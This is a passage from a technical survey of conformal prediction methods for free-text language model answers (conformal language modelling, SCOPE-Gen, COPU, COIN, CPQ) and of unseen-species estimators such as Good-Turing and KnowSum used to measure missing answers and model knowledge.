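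The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would still contain the correct answer 80% of the time, but only by including about 80% of all options. Lower error rates require more calibration questions. For an error rate of 5%, nine questions give $k=10$, and since there is no tenth score, the set has to include every option. Avoiding this requires at least 19 questions.

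### An average over questions

The guaranteed coverage of 80% is an average. If three quarters of the questions are about geography and the rest about chemistry, the sets could contain the correct answer for 95% of the geography questions and only 35% of the chemistry questions. The guarantee holds even though the empty set in the table lacks the correct answer. Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each input separately for arbitrary continuous distributions.

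The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky choice of calibration questions can produce a threshold that is too low for all later questions. The coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*). With a target of 80%, its standard deviation is 0.12 for nine calibration questions and about 0.013 for 999.

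Extra calibration questions don't help, though, if they don't resemble the new ones.

### Why free text breaks the recipe

The set must include every answer that passes the threshold, but when answers are free text, there are too many to list. A long correct answer might have a probability of 0.00000001, and up to 100 million strings could be at least that probable.

An obvious shortcut is to draw some answers and keep those that pass, but the correct answer may not be among them. If ten samples include it for only 70% of questions, no way of choosing among those samples can reach 90% coverage. In the earlier notation, $Q$, the probability that the correct answer is unsampled, averages 0.3 over the questions. Every method for free text therefore needs a rule for questions where no sample is correct. (Noorani and colleagues add an everything-else label to some sets, a placeholder that stands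 for all answers not sampled.)

Many methods allow for differences in wording by using an admission function, which compares a sampled answer with the reference answer and accepts or rejects it. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable answer.

### Calibrating when to stop

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the sampling procedure itself. The model writes up to 20 answers, one at a time. The procedure discards an answer if its length-normalised probability is too low or if it overlaps too much with an answer already kept. Each time it keeps an answer, it computes a confidence score for the set of kept answers, such as the sum of their probabilities, and stops once that score is high enough. The cut-offs for probability, overlap and confidence form a setting.

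To choose a setting, Quach and colleagues try many of them on the calibration questions. A setting fails on a question if the final set contains no answer that the admission function accepts. If $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable failure rate, they compute how likely a setting with a true failure rate of $\varepsilon$ would be to do this well by luck:

$$p=P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\varepsilon)\le\text{number of failures}\big)$$

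With 100 calibration questions and $\varepsilon=0.3$, a setting that fails on 22 questions has $p=0.048$ and passes at the 5% level, but one that fails on 23 has $p=0.076$ and doesn't.

Testing more settings makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Quach and colleagues therefore use part of the calibration data to rank the settings by how promising they look. They then test the settings in that order on the remaining data and stop at the first one that fails. Among the settings that passed, they use the one with the best combination of small sets and few unnecessary samples.

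The method guarantees, with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration questions, that at least 70% of new questions get a set with an acceptable answer. This is stricter than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) points out that the method is not conformal prediction in the strict sense, despite its name.

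If none of the 20 samples is acceptable, the question counts as a failure, so the method doesn't assume that the model can answer everything. But the share of such questions has to be below $\varepsilon$. If the model produces no acceptable sample for 30% of questions and $\varepsilon$ is 20%, the method will almost certainly reject every setting when the calibration set is large enough. It then returns no sets, even for easy questions.

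The procedure uses the reference answer only in the admission function, so the guarantee is only as good as that function. For trivia questions, Quach and colleagues require an exact match after removing articles, capital letters and punctuation. They show that the guarantee still holds if the function is too strict, because rejecting some good answers can only make the procedure more cautious, but it may not hold if the function is too lenient. For chest X-ray reports, their function checks whether 14 automatically assigned labels match those of a radiologist's report. The labels don't distinguish left from right, so a report can pass even if it places a finding in the wrong lung.

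Most answers in a set may still be wrong. In one example, about a piece of a boat found off Oregon, the procedure kept eight of 19 news summaries, and only the last one it kept was acceptable. For long answers, Quach and colleagues therefore run a second calibration to highlight individual sentences and limit how often the highlights include a wrong one.

### Filtering in stages

Calibration can be expensive if doctors have to judge the answers, and conformal language modelling may need verdicts on all 20 samples for each calibration question. SCOPE-Gen, the method of Kladny and colleagues, needs fewer verdicts because the judging stops at the first acceptable answer.

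Its first stage draws answers until a running score passes a threshold. The simplest running score is the number of answers drawn so far. During calibration, the admission function compares each question's samples with the reference answer, one by one. The question's score is the running score at the first acceptable sample, and the threshold is the usual quantile of these scores.

Two filters then shrink the set. The diversity filter starts with a random answer and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. The quality filter adds answers in order of estimated quality, best first. Each filter has its own calibrated stopping point. The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the first stage finds one and neither filter removes them all, so the probabilities multiply:

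$$P(\text{final set})=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{survives diversity filter}\mid\text{found})\times P(\text{survives quality filter}\mid\text{survived so far})$$

For a 70% guarantee overall, the three stages could each have a guarantee of about 88.8%, since the overall guarantee is the product of the three. Each stage uses a separate part of the calibration questions, which keeps the three guarantees independent.

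If no sample is acceptable within the limit, the question gets an infinite score. With 200 questions for the first stage and a rate of 0.888, the threshold is the 179th smallest score, so it stays finite with up to 21 infinite scores. With 22, the calibration fails, and only the set of all possible texts would satisfy the guarantee. The filter stages leave out questions whose earlier set has no acceptable answer, because the filter has no acceptable answer to remove by mistake.

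Kladny and colleagues compared conformal language modelling with SCOPE-Gen at a target of 70%, with 600 calibration questions and 300 repetitions. Each cell gives the two methods' results in that order.

| Task | Answers judged per calibration question | Answers in the final set | Failed calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.6 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 0% / 0% |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 / 4.2 | 14.4 / 7.4 | 24% / 20% |
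| News summaries | 20.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 2% / 6% |

The savings are large, though SCOPE-Gen failed somewhat more often on news summaries. All the judging in these experiments was automatic, so the method remains untested with calibration by human experts, the case that motivates it.

### Predicting how many samples to draw

Generative Prediction Sets, a method by Shahrokhi and colleagues, fixes the number of answers to draw before the model writes any. For each calibration question, let $K$ be the number of samples needed to get the first acceptable one. The method then only has to predict a number $\hat K$ that is at least $K$ for 80% of new questions, because $\hat K$ samples will then include an acceptable answer 80% of the time.

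The prediction starts from an estimate $\hat f(x)$ of the probability that one sample is acceptable. A small model learns this from a separate set of questions with reference answers, using only information about the question, such as the language model's internal state after reading it. If the estimate were exact, the number of samples needed for an error rate of $\alpha$ would be

$$\hat q(x)=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\hat f(x))}\right\rceil$$

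For $\alpha=0.2$, the prediction $\hat q$ is 3 samples if $\hat f$ is 0.5 and 16 if it is 0.1. The estimate may be wrong, so the method gives each calibration question the score $\max(0,K-\hat q)$, the number of samples by which the prediction fell short. It then adds the usual quantile of these scores to every prediction. If the quantile is 2, the predictions of 3 and 16 samples become 5 and 18.

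Shahrokhi and colleagues drew at most 25 samples. When none was acceptable, they set $K$ to 26, meaning "more than 25". If the prediction for a new question exceeds 25, the method abstains, which formally means returning the set of all possible texts. Unlike conformal language modelling, the method can abstain on hard questions and still give useful sets for easy ones.

GPT-4o mini produced a correct answer in its first 25 samples for about 85% of questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Any method limited to those samples must therefore abstain on some questions if the target is above 85%. Conformal language modelling abstained on every question until the target came down to 80%.

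An abstention formally counts as a success because it is treated as returning the set of all texts, which includes the correct answer, so the coverage figure is easy to misread. Shahrokhi and colleagues report that, at targets near 90%, the better version of their method gave a useful set with a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on three of their datasets. Up to half of the 90% may therefore be abstentions.

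The method also draws the same number of samples whether the first five answers all agree or all differ. This keeps it simple and lets the model generate all the answers at once, but the method ignores the information in how often each answer appears.

### Adding the reference answer to the candidates

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, avoid the problem of missing correct answers in a more direct way. They sample a few answers, typically five, remove duplicates, and add the reference answer if it is not already there. They then feed each candidate back to the model with the question and multiply its token probabilities to get $f(y)$. The score is

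$$s(y)=1-\frac{e^{f(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(y')}}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates. The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction. The threshold comes from the scores of the reference answers to the calibration questions, and the set for a new question contains all candidates that pass.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues add the reference answer to the candidates for test questions too, but nobody has that answer in real use. Their method therefore guarantees only that the correct answer would pass the threshold if it were among the candidates. If this holds for 90% of questions but the samples lack the correct answer for 30%, a real user would get a set containing the correct answer for between 60% and 70% of questions.

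With a target of 75% on TriviaQA, COPU had a measured coverage of 74.5% and averaged 1.47 answers per set. Conformal language modelling had a coverage of 76.5% and averaged 2.26 answers. The comparison isn't fair, since only COPU's candidates were certain to include the correct answer. Conformal language modelling counts a question as a failure if none of its samples is correct. Wang, Jiang and colleagues wrongly include it among the earlier sampling methods that they say assume every question's samples contain a correct answer.

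The score works poorly for long answers because their probabilities are so small that $e^{f(y)}$ is close to 1 for every candidate. With five candidates, each gets a score of about 0.8, whether it is right or wrong.

### Answering only some questions

A set of answers is awkward for someone who needs just one. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses reference answers to decide when a model should answer. The model writes its most likely answer, and a reference-free score such as semantic entropy measures its uncertainty. The system gives the answer only if the score is at most a threshold $t$. The aim is to limit the error rate *among the questions it answers*.

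For each possible threshold, COIN counts how many calibration questions the system would answer, $m$, and how many of those answers don't match the reference answer, $w$. The true error rate could be higher than $w/m$ by chance. COIN therefore computes an upper limit, the largest error rate $R$ at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely:

$$\bar R(t)=\sup\big\{R: P(\text{Binomial}(m,R)\le w)\ge\delta\big\}$$

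This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and $\delta=0.05$ gives 95% confidence. With 100 answered questions, four errors give an upper limit of 8.9% and five give 10.2%. An acceptable error rate of 10% therefore allows at most four errors in this sample.

COIN does not assume that a correct answer is among the samples. A wrong answer counts as an error only if the system gives it instead of abstaining. The guarantee also accounts for confident mistakes, because they appear as errors among the calibration questions with low uncertainty. On datasets like those of Ma and colleagues, where nearly half of unanimous answers were wrong, even the lowest threshold on semantic entropy would fail a 10% error limit, and COIN would probably answer no questions.

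The paper describes two rules for choosing the threshold, and both have problems. The printed rule takes the largest $t$ for which the upper limit is acceptable at $t$ *and at every lower threshold*. But very low thresholds leave few answered questions, and even with no errors, it takes 29 of them to bring the limit below 10%. Taken literally, the rule would never select a threshold. The other rule takes the largest threshold with an acceptable limit. This picks the best of many noisy results, so the 95% confidence is no longer guaranteed. Starting from a threshold fixed in advance, high enough to leave plenty of answered questions, and raising it until the limit first becomes unacceptable would solve both problems.

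In the experiments, average error rates stayed below the limit. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a limit of 15%, the error rate among answered questions was 12.6% with half the data used for calibration and 10.2% with a tenth. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the same model at the same limit kept 85% of its correct answers, compared with 49% under an earlier method. These averages are encouraging, but they don't show how often a single calibration kept the error rate within the limit, which is what the 95% refers to.

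For open questions, COIN's experiments counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.7. If the correct answer is "KRAS G12C", the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" might well pass that test, and the guaranteed error rate would not include the mistake.

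## What if the correct answer is not among the samples?

The coverage of answer sets built only from samples can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, a limit that *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also describes. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured that share by sampling 50 answers per question. Qwen3-8B produced the reference answer for 77% of TriviaQA questions but only 35% of those in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to make models fail. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, did so for 84% and 37%, so neither model could reach 40% coverage on SimpleQA.

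Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), the method of Noorani and colleagues, removes this limit by adding the everything-else label to some sets. The "query oracle" is a model that one can sample from. CPQ also connects missing mass to reference answers more directly than the other methods do.

### The everything-else label

The label stands for all answers that are not in the sample. For the ten-answer sample, the set might be {A, B}, or {A, B, C, D, E}, or all five classes plus the label. The last of these contains every possible answer, so it can't miss the correct one, but it rules nothing out. (Classifiers can face a similar problem. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) considers images that may show people never seen before.)

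With the label, any coverage target is achievable, since one could put the label in every set. The difficulty is to use it rarely. Drawing more answers helps, because the correct answer is then more likely to be in the sample, but each answer costs another generation. Noorani and colleagues write this trade-off as an optimisation problem:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{label in set}]+\text{number of sampled classes in set}\big]$$

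subject to two constraints: the set must cover the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the average number of answers drawn per question must not exceed a budget $B$. The price of the label, $\lambda$, is in units of sampled answers. If $\lambda$ is 100, the set of all five classes costs 5, and adding the label raises the cost to 105. Noorani and colleagues assume a very large $\lambda$, so their method will accept many extra answers in a set to avoid one label.

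The paper first works out how to divide the samples among questions, then how to build the sets once the samples are drawn. It acknowledges that solving these steps separately only approximates the joint optimum. Both steps also rely on the strong assumption that the model's answer distribution matches the truth.

### Sampling while it still pays

Before any sampling, the expected missing mass after $t$ draws is $\sum_c\pi_c(1-\pi_c)^t$. One more draw changes it by

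$$\Delta(t)=-\sum_c\pi_c^2(1-\pi_c)^t$$

This is negative and moves towards zero as $t$ grows, so each extra answer helps less than the one before.

Suppose a model has two equally likely answers to one question and twenty equally likely answers to another, and we can draw twenty samples in total. With ten samples each, the expected missing masses are 0.001 and 0.599, averaging 0.30. Moving five samples from the first question to the second gives 0.031 and 0.463, averaging 0.25. Moving a sixth would raise the average slightly.

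If an extra sample would help one question more than the last sample helped another, moving a sample from the second question to the first lowers the average. At the optimum, no such move remains. Noorani and colleagues use this exchange argument to prove that sampling should stop at about the same rate of fall for every question, a threshold $\beta^*$.

Whether to keep sampling a question depends on how fast the missing mass is falling, not how large it is. If a question has a thousand equally likely answers, each sample reduces the missing mass by at most 0.001, so the best policy is to stop sampling it almost immediately, with nearly all the probability still unseen. Under this policy, samples go mainly to questions where the model has several plausible answers but not hundreds.

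### Estimating the fall from doubletons

The true probabilities are unknown, so CPQ needs to estimate $\Delta$ from the counts. The size of the fall, $\sum_c\pi_c^2(1-\pi_c)^t$, is also the probability that the next two answers will share a class that the first $t$ answers missed. Any two answers in a finished sample are equally likely to have come last, so the fraction of pairs whose answers match each other and no other answer estimates this probability. The ten-answer sample has 45 pairs, and two of them meet this condition (the two Bs and the two Cs), so the estimate is 2/45, or about 0.044.

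The algebra is similar to that for Good-Turing. A class turns up exactly twice in $t+2$ draws with probability $\binom{t+2}{2}\pi_c^2(1-\pi_c)^t$. Adding this up over classes gives the expected number of doubletons, $f_2$, so

$$\Delta(t)=-\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{t+2}[f_2]}{(t+2)(t+1)}\approx-\frac{2f_2}{t^2}$$

The last step uses the doubletons in the current sample and replaces the denominator with $t^2$, which makes little difference when $t$ is large. (Noorani and colleagues write $N_2$ for $f_2$.) For the ten-answer sample, the result is −2 × 2/100 = −0.04, so an eleventh answer should reduce the missing mass by about 0.04.

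This estimate is exact if a single class holds all the missing mass, but too large if several classes share it. Suppose again that the missing mass is 0.2. If it all belongs to one class F, the next answer is F with probability 0.2, and seeing F reduces the missing mass by 0.2, so the expected fall is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If twenty equally likely classes share it, the expected fall is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, and the estimate is twenty times too large. As with the other estimates based on counts, the sample looks the same in both cases.

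A more obvious approach, comparing the Good-Turing estimates before and after each additional answer, is noisy. If the eleventh answer is new, the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.27, although the true missing mass can only have fallen. If it matches D instead, the estimate drops to 0.09. Noorani and colleagues simulated two distributions over 100 classes, one uniform and the other increasingly uneven, and found that the doubleton estimate followed the true rate with much smaller fluctuations.

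### When to stop

The intended rule is to keep sampling until the estimated fall is smaller than the threshold. The estimate for the ten-answer sample is −0.04, so sampling would stop there with $\beta^*=-0.05$ but continue with $\beta^*=-0.03$.

The printed algorithm reverses the inequality, so it stops when the estimate is at or *below* $\beta^*$. For negative values, that means stopping when the missing mass is falling fast. Taken literally, the algorithm would usually stop as soon as the first two answers agreed, because one doubleton among two answers gives an estimate of −0.5. The theorem and the surrounding text indicate that the opposite inequality was intended.

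The intended rule needs a minimum number of answers, because a single answer can't contain a doubleton. The estimate therefore starts at zero, and sampling would stop after the first answer. The estimate is also zero both when ten answers all agree and when they all differ. Stopping makes sense when they all agree. When they all differ, stopping is right if the model has a thousand possible answers but premature if it has twenty. Noorani and colleagues mention that the estimates are unreliable when samples are very small.

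To set $\beta^*$, they try a range of values on some of the calibration questions and choose one that keeps the average number of answers within the budget. This step does not use the reference answers.

### When to include the label

Once the samples are drawn, the problem resembles packing a bag. Including a sampled class $c$ adds $\pi(c\mid x)$ to the coverage and costs 1. Including the label adds the missing mass $M$ and costs $\lambda$. The best solution takes the items with the most coverage per unit of cost until it reaches the target. With a large enough $\lambda$, every sampled class for every question comes before any label. Noorani and colleagues turn this order into a score, where lower means earlier:

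$$S(x,c)=1-\pi(c\mid x)\ \text{ for a sampled class},\qquad S(x,\text{label})=2-M$$

Sampled classes score between 0 and 1, and the label scores between 1 and 2. Questions with the largest missing mass get the label first.

In practice, both $\pi$ and $M$ must be estimated from the counts. For $M$, CPQ uses the Good-Turing estimate, which is 0.2 in the example. For the probability of a class that appears $r$ times among $t$ answers, the paper gives the matching Good-Turing formula, $\frac{r+1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_{r+1}}{f_r}$. The formula fails badly on small samples. The most frequent answer always gets a probability of zero, because no class appears one more time than it does. In the ten-answer sample, B and C also get zero, because no class appears three times, and the two singletons get 0.2 each. A set built from these estimates would include D and E before A.

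The experiments therefore use the observed shares, scaled down so that they and the missing mass sum to one, as in the first step of the Chao-Shen correction.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Good-Turing probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled share | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Score from rescaled share | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.80 |

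The threshold is computed from calibration questions, as usual in split conformal prediction. Each question contributes the score of its reference answer, or the score of the label if no sample matches the reference answer. A threshold of 0.85 would give the set {A, B, C}. A threshold of 1.5 would give all five classes, and one of 1.85 would add the label.

The threshold exceeds 1 only if too many calibration questions have no correct sample. Suppose the samples contain the correct answer for 70% of questions and the target is 90%. The label must then cover two thirds of the remaining 30%. The missing mass is useful here to the extent that it predicts which questions have no correct sample. If it predicted them perfectly, 20% of sets would need the label, compared with 67% if it did no better than chance.

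### What the guarantee needs from the model

As with split conformal prediction in general, the coverage guarantee holds whether or not the model is accurate. Replacing the Good-Turing estimate with a random number between 0 and 1 would lead to more labels, but the sets would still reach the target coverage.

The claim that CPQ uses as few labels as possible, by contrast, requires the model's answer distribution to match the truth. It fails most clearly when a model repeats a misconception. If all the answers wrongly agree on "KRAS G12D", the estimated missing mass is 0, so sampling stops early and the label gets the highest possible score, 2. The question is also the last to be labeled, even though it needs the label most.

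Calibration still maintains coverage on average. If such mistakes are common among the calibration questions, they raise the threshold, which adds the label to other sets, including many that already contain the correct answer. In an extreme case, the threshold reaches 2 and every set includes the label. With a target of 90%, this happens when more than about a tenth of the calibration questions have neither a correct sample nor a singleton.

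The reverse error occurs with questions that have many correct answers. If a model names a different Beethoven piece each time, the missing mass is high and the label comes early, even though every sampled answer may be correct.

### Results on three tasks

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on three tasks with free-text answers. The table gives the average number of samples per question in their main comparison of CPQ with simpler versions of the method.

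| Task | Questions | Model | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape from the code that draws it | 250 | Llama-3-8B | 30 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 300 | Mixtral-8x7B | 7 |
| Working out dates | 250 | Llama-3-8B | 20 |

Noorani and colleagues also compared CPQ with conformal language modelling and SCOPE-Gen. Neither baseline was designed to use an everything-else label, so they added it to the possible outputs of both. They then gave CPQ the same average number of samples as the baselines, or the smaller number where the two baselines differed in the wider comparison. Each cell below shows the share of sets that contain the label, with the measured coverage in brackets.

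| Task | Target | CPQ | Conformal language modelling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80% | 0% (79%) | 48% (83%) | 0% (84%) |
| GSM8K | 90% | 0% (89%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (86%) |
| GSM8K | 95% | 16% (95%) | 70% (93%) | 61% (93%) |
| GSM8K | 97% | 48% (96%) | 74% (93%) | 56% (93%) |
| Shapes | 60% | 7% (61%) | 40% (58%) | 38% (68%) |
| Shapes | 90% | 76% (90%) | 77% (88%) | 93% (95%) |
| Dates | 70% | 25% (71%) | 32% (68%) | 51% (78%) |
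| Dates | 90% | 72% (90%) | 63% (84%) | 92% (96%) |

The headline result is on GSM8K at a 95% target, where 16% of CPQ's sets included the label, compared with 70% and 61% for the baselines. The difference is large, even though SCOPE-Gen's figure varied between random splits of the data (standard deviation 26 percentage points). But this is close to the most favourable result for CPQ. At a 97% target, its advantage over SCOPE-Gen is only eight points, and on the shape task at 90%, all three methods put the label in at least three quarters of their sets.

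The baselines' figures also partly reflect how the label was added. On GSM8K with a target of 80%, conformal language modelling used the label in 48% of sets, while CPQ never needed it and drew no more samples on average. A shortage of correct samples is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the 48%. SCOPE-Gen often exceeded its target, and some of its labels only added coverage beyond that target.

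A set with the label always counts as covering the correct answer, so coverage can be high even when few sets give useful answers. Subtracting the share of labelled sets from the coverage gives the share of questions whose set contains a correct answer but not the label. For CPQ on GSM8K, this share is 89% at a coverage target of 90%, 79% at 95% and 48% at 97%. On the shape task, it falls from 54% at a target of 60% to 14% at 90%. Past a certain point, raising the target mostly replaces informative sets with uninformative ones.

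### What each principle contributes

Noorani and colleagues also tested the two principles separately. Their simplest version draws the same number of answers for every question and uses a single cut-off $\tau$. It includes the label if the missing mass is at least $\tau$, then adds sampled answers, most common first, until their total probability exceeds $1-\tau$. (As printed, calibration picks the smallest $\tau$ with enough coverage. That would always be 0, which puts the label in every set, so they presumably used the largest.)

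The next version adds the stopping rule, and full CPQ also adds the new score. The clearest figures come from a test of GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Each cell shows the share of sets with the label and the average number of sampled answers per set.

| Target | Simplest version | With stopping rule | Full CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16%, 0.85 | 11%, 1.20 | 4%, 3.47 |
| 65% | 19%, 0.89 | 16%, 1.28 | 11%, 2.89 |
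| 70% | 23%, 0.89 | 22%, 1.04 | 18%, 1.93 |
| 80% | 48%, 1.15 | 41%, 1.77 | 40%, 1.70 |

At a target of 60%, CPQ avoids three quarters of the "none of these" labels, but its sets are four times as large, as expected with a heavy penalty on the label. Whether this is better depends on the user, since someone who has to check every answer by hand might prefer a short set and an occasional "none of these". At 80%, the new score makes almost no difference, and most of the small gain comes from the stopping rule. On the three main tasks, the two principles together helped most when the budget was small.

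In the last column, the average set size falls from 3.47 to 1.70 as the target rises, even though under the printed rule a higher target raises the threshold, which can only add answers to a set. A possible explanation is in the first version of the paper, where Noorani and colleagues write that CPQ removes the other answers from a set once the label is in it. If the experiments did this, a labelled set could omit a correct answer that the model had sampled and still count as covering it. The label in these results is therefore best read as "the answer could be anything", whether or not the model sampled it.

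### What counts as correct

Noorani and colleagues mark an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer after they convert the text to lowercase and remove articles, punctuation and extra spaces. This works well for GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. It is riskier for dates, since "May 1, 2021" doesn't match "05/01/2021".

If a correct answer fails the match on a calibration question, CPQ treats it as unsampled. The question then contributes a score between 1 and 2 instead of one below 1, which can raise the threshold and lead to more labels. The guarantee still holds, but it covers exact matches, and some of the labels compensate for correct answers that the match missed because of their wording.

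Grouping uses a looser standard. Llama-3-8B compares two answers in both directions, and they match if one entails the other and the reverse direction is at least neutral. This fixes the BSkyB problem, because "1998" now matches "1 October 1998". But a new answer joins a class if it matches *any* member, so "5 March 1998" could join the same class through "1998". Such mergers can lower the estimated missing mass.

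In a test on TriviaQA, the label appeared in similar shares of sets under four grouping methods: 42% to 44% at a target of 80%, and 8% to 10% at a target of 60%. This suggests that CPQ is not especially sensitive to the choice of grouping method, although all four methods could share a mistake.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines how a guarantee depends on the grader in systems that translate questions into database queries. Running the queries both grades the answers and sorts them into groups, so the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores are not independent. CPQ avoids that particular link by using a language model for grouping and exact matching for grading, but as a result it has two definitions of "the same answer".

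### A test by another researcher

CPQ relies on the missing mass to identify questions that lack a correct sample. Azizi tested this directly in November 2026 on 29 model-dataset pairs, using five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The samples lacked the correct answer for about a third of the questions.

For these tests, AUROC is the probability that a question with no correct sample gets a higher score than a question with one. The Good-Turing estimate reached only 0.55, barely above chance. Catching 90% of the questions with no correct sample would have required flagging all the questions that had one as well.

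Azizi then compared several rules for adding an everything-else label, with a coverage target of 90%. Here the label counts as a success only if the correct answer is missing from the sample, which is a stricter criterion than Noorani and colleagues used.

| Rule | Sets with the label | Labels that were needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on reference answers | 46% | 57% | 92% |
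| Entropy of answers to the same rephrasing | 51% | 48% | 92% |
| Good-Turing estimate with its own cut-off | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| CPQ's score and threshold | 85% | 38% | 99% |

CPQ's rule put the label in every set for 24 of the 29 combinations. The likely cause is the extreme case described earlier, in which the threshold reaches 2 because too many calibration questions have no correct sample and no singletons. This is more likely with factual questions than with arithmetic, because a model that gets a fact wrong tends to repeat the same wrong answer, while mistakes in a long calculation can lead to many different ones. That may be why CPQ did much better on GSM8K.

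The test isn't a full trial of CPQ because it used 50 answers for every question instead of the stopping rule. The answers also came from five rephrasings of each question, ten per rephrasing, whereas Good-Turing assumes independent draws from one distribution. The sampling temperature of 0.5 probably reduced the number of singletons further. None of this affects the coverage guarantee, which held comfortably, but it may exaggerate how often CPQ would need the label in normal use.

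Azizi's detector, which did best, combines fifteen features, including the sizes of the two largest classes, several entropies and the share of refusals. It is trained on reference answers for other combinations of model and dataset. Its training data may therefore include the test questions, answered by a different model, which could make it perform better than it would on entirely new questions.

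Azizi also tried restricting the guarantee instead of adding a label. Before any sampling, a classifier predicts from the question whether the model will produce the correct answer. Calibration then uses only the questions for which it predicts success. If the prediction is wrong for a share $\rho$ of them, coverage among these questions can't exceed $1-\rho$. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 74% for the selected questions, compared with 65% for all questions in the same tests. Selecting questions this way helped, but not nearly enough to make the label unnecessary.

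## What can unseen counts say about a model's knowledge as a whole?

Ten answers are too few to estimate the missing mass reliably for one question. The same statistics work better on very large samples, and researchers have used them in two ways to study a whole model. One approach samples the model's output and estimates how many more correct items the model could produce. The other counts facts in the training data and derives a minimum error rate from the counts.

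### How many theorems can a model name?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems. They also asked 3,000 times for a list of 50 human diseases. Each name in a list counts as one draw from the model's distribution over names under that fixed prompt, so the theorem lists supply up to 600,000 draws per model. Their method, KnowSum, discards names that it can't find in reference works, merges different names for the same item and counts how often each item appears. It then estimates how many new items further lists would contain.

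The last step is an old problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) retell the story in *Estimating the number of unseen species* and give the answer Good and Toulmin later found, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

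In general, let $f_i$ be the number of items that appear exactly $i$ times, and let the future sample be $t$ times as large as the present one. The expected number of new items is then about

$$\hat U(t)=tf_1-t^2f_2+t^3f_3-\dots$$

To see why, suppose an item appears $\lambda$ times on average in a sample of the present size. The chance of missing it now and seeing it later is $e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-t\lambda})$. Expanding the bracket gives $e^{-\lambda}\big(t\lambda-t^2\lambda^2/2!+\dots\big)$, and $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$ is the chance that the item appears exactly $i$ times. Summing these chances over items gives the expected values of $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on. For one more draw, $t=1/n$, the first term is $f_1/n$, the Good-Turing estimate.

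The formula works up to $t=1$ but breaks down soon after, because the powers of $t$ grow large enough to dominate the sum. For four more years of trapping ($t=2$), the formula gives 8,388 new species when applied to Corbet's table, which stops at species caught 15 times, but −188,220 if the table's last column is left out.

Smoothing fixes this by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that most of the swings cancel. Li and colleagues call their version the smoothed Good-Turing estimator:

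$$\hat U(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_if_i,\qquad h_i=-(-t)^i\,P\!\left(\text{Binomial}\Big(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\Big)\ge i\right)$$

With $k=7$, the butterfly table now gives a plausible 122 new species for the four years. Li and colleagues choose $k$ by testing several values on held-out data. They summarise the result as the seen knowledge ratio, the number of items seen divided by the estimated total:

$$\mathrm{SKR}(t)=\frac{N_{\text{seen}}}{N_{\text{seen}}+\hat U(t)}$$

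The main results use $t=100$. For theorems, that means predicting what up to 60 million further names would contain.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
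| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

The estimate can change how the models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named were rare.

### The validity check as a reference answer

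KnowSum checks theorems against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and diseases against a standard catalogue called the Disease Ontology. These works serve the same purpose as reference answers elsewhere. Missing mass covers anything new that a model might write, whether true or invented, but KnowSum counts only new items that would pass the check, so it estimates only correct answers.

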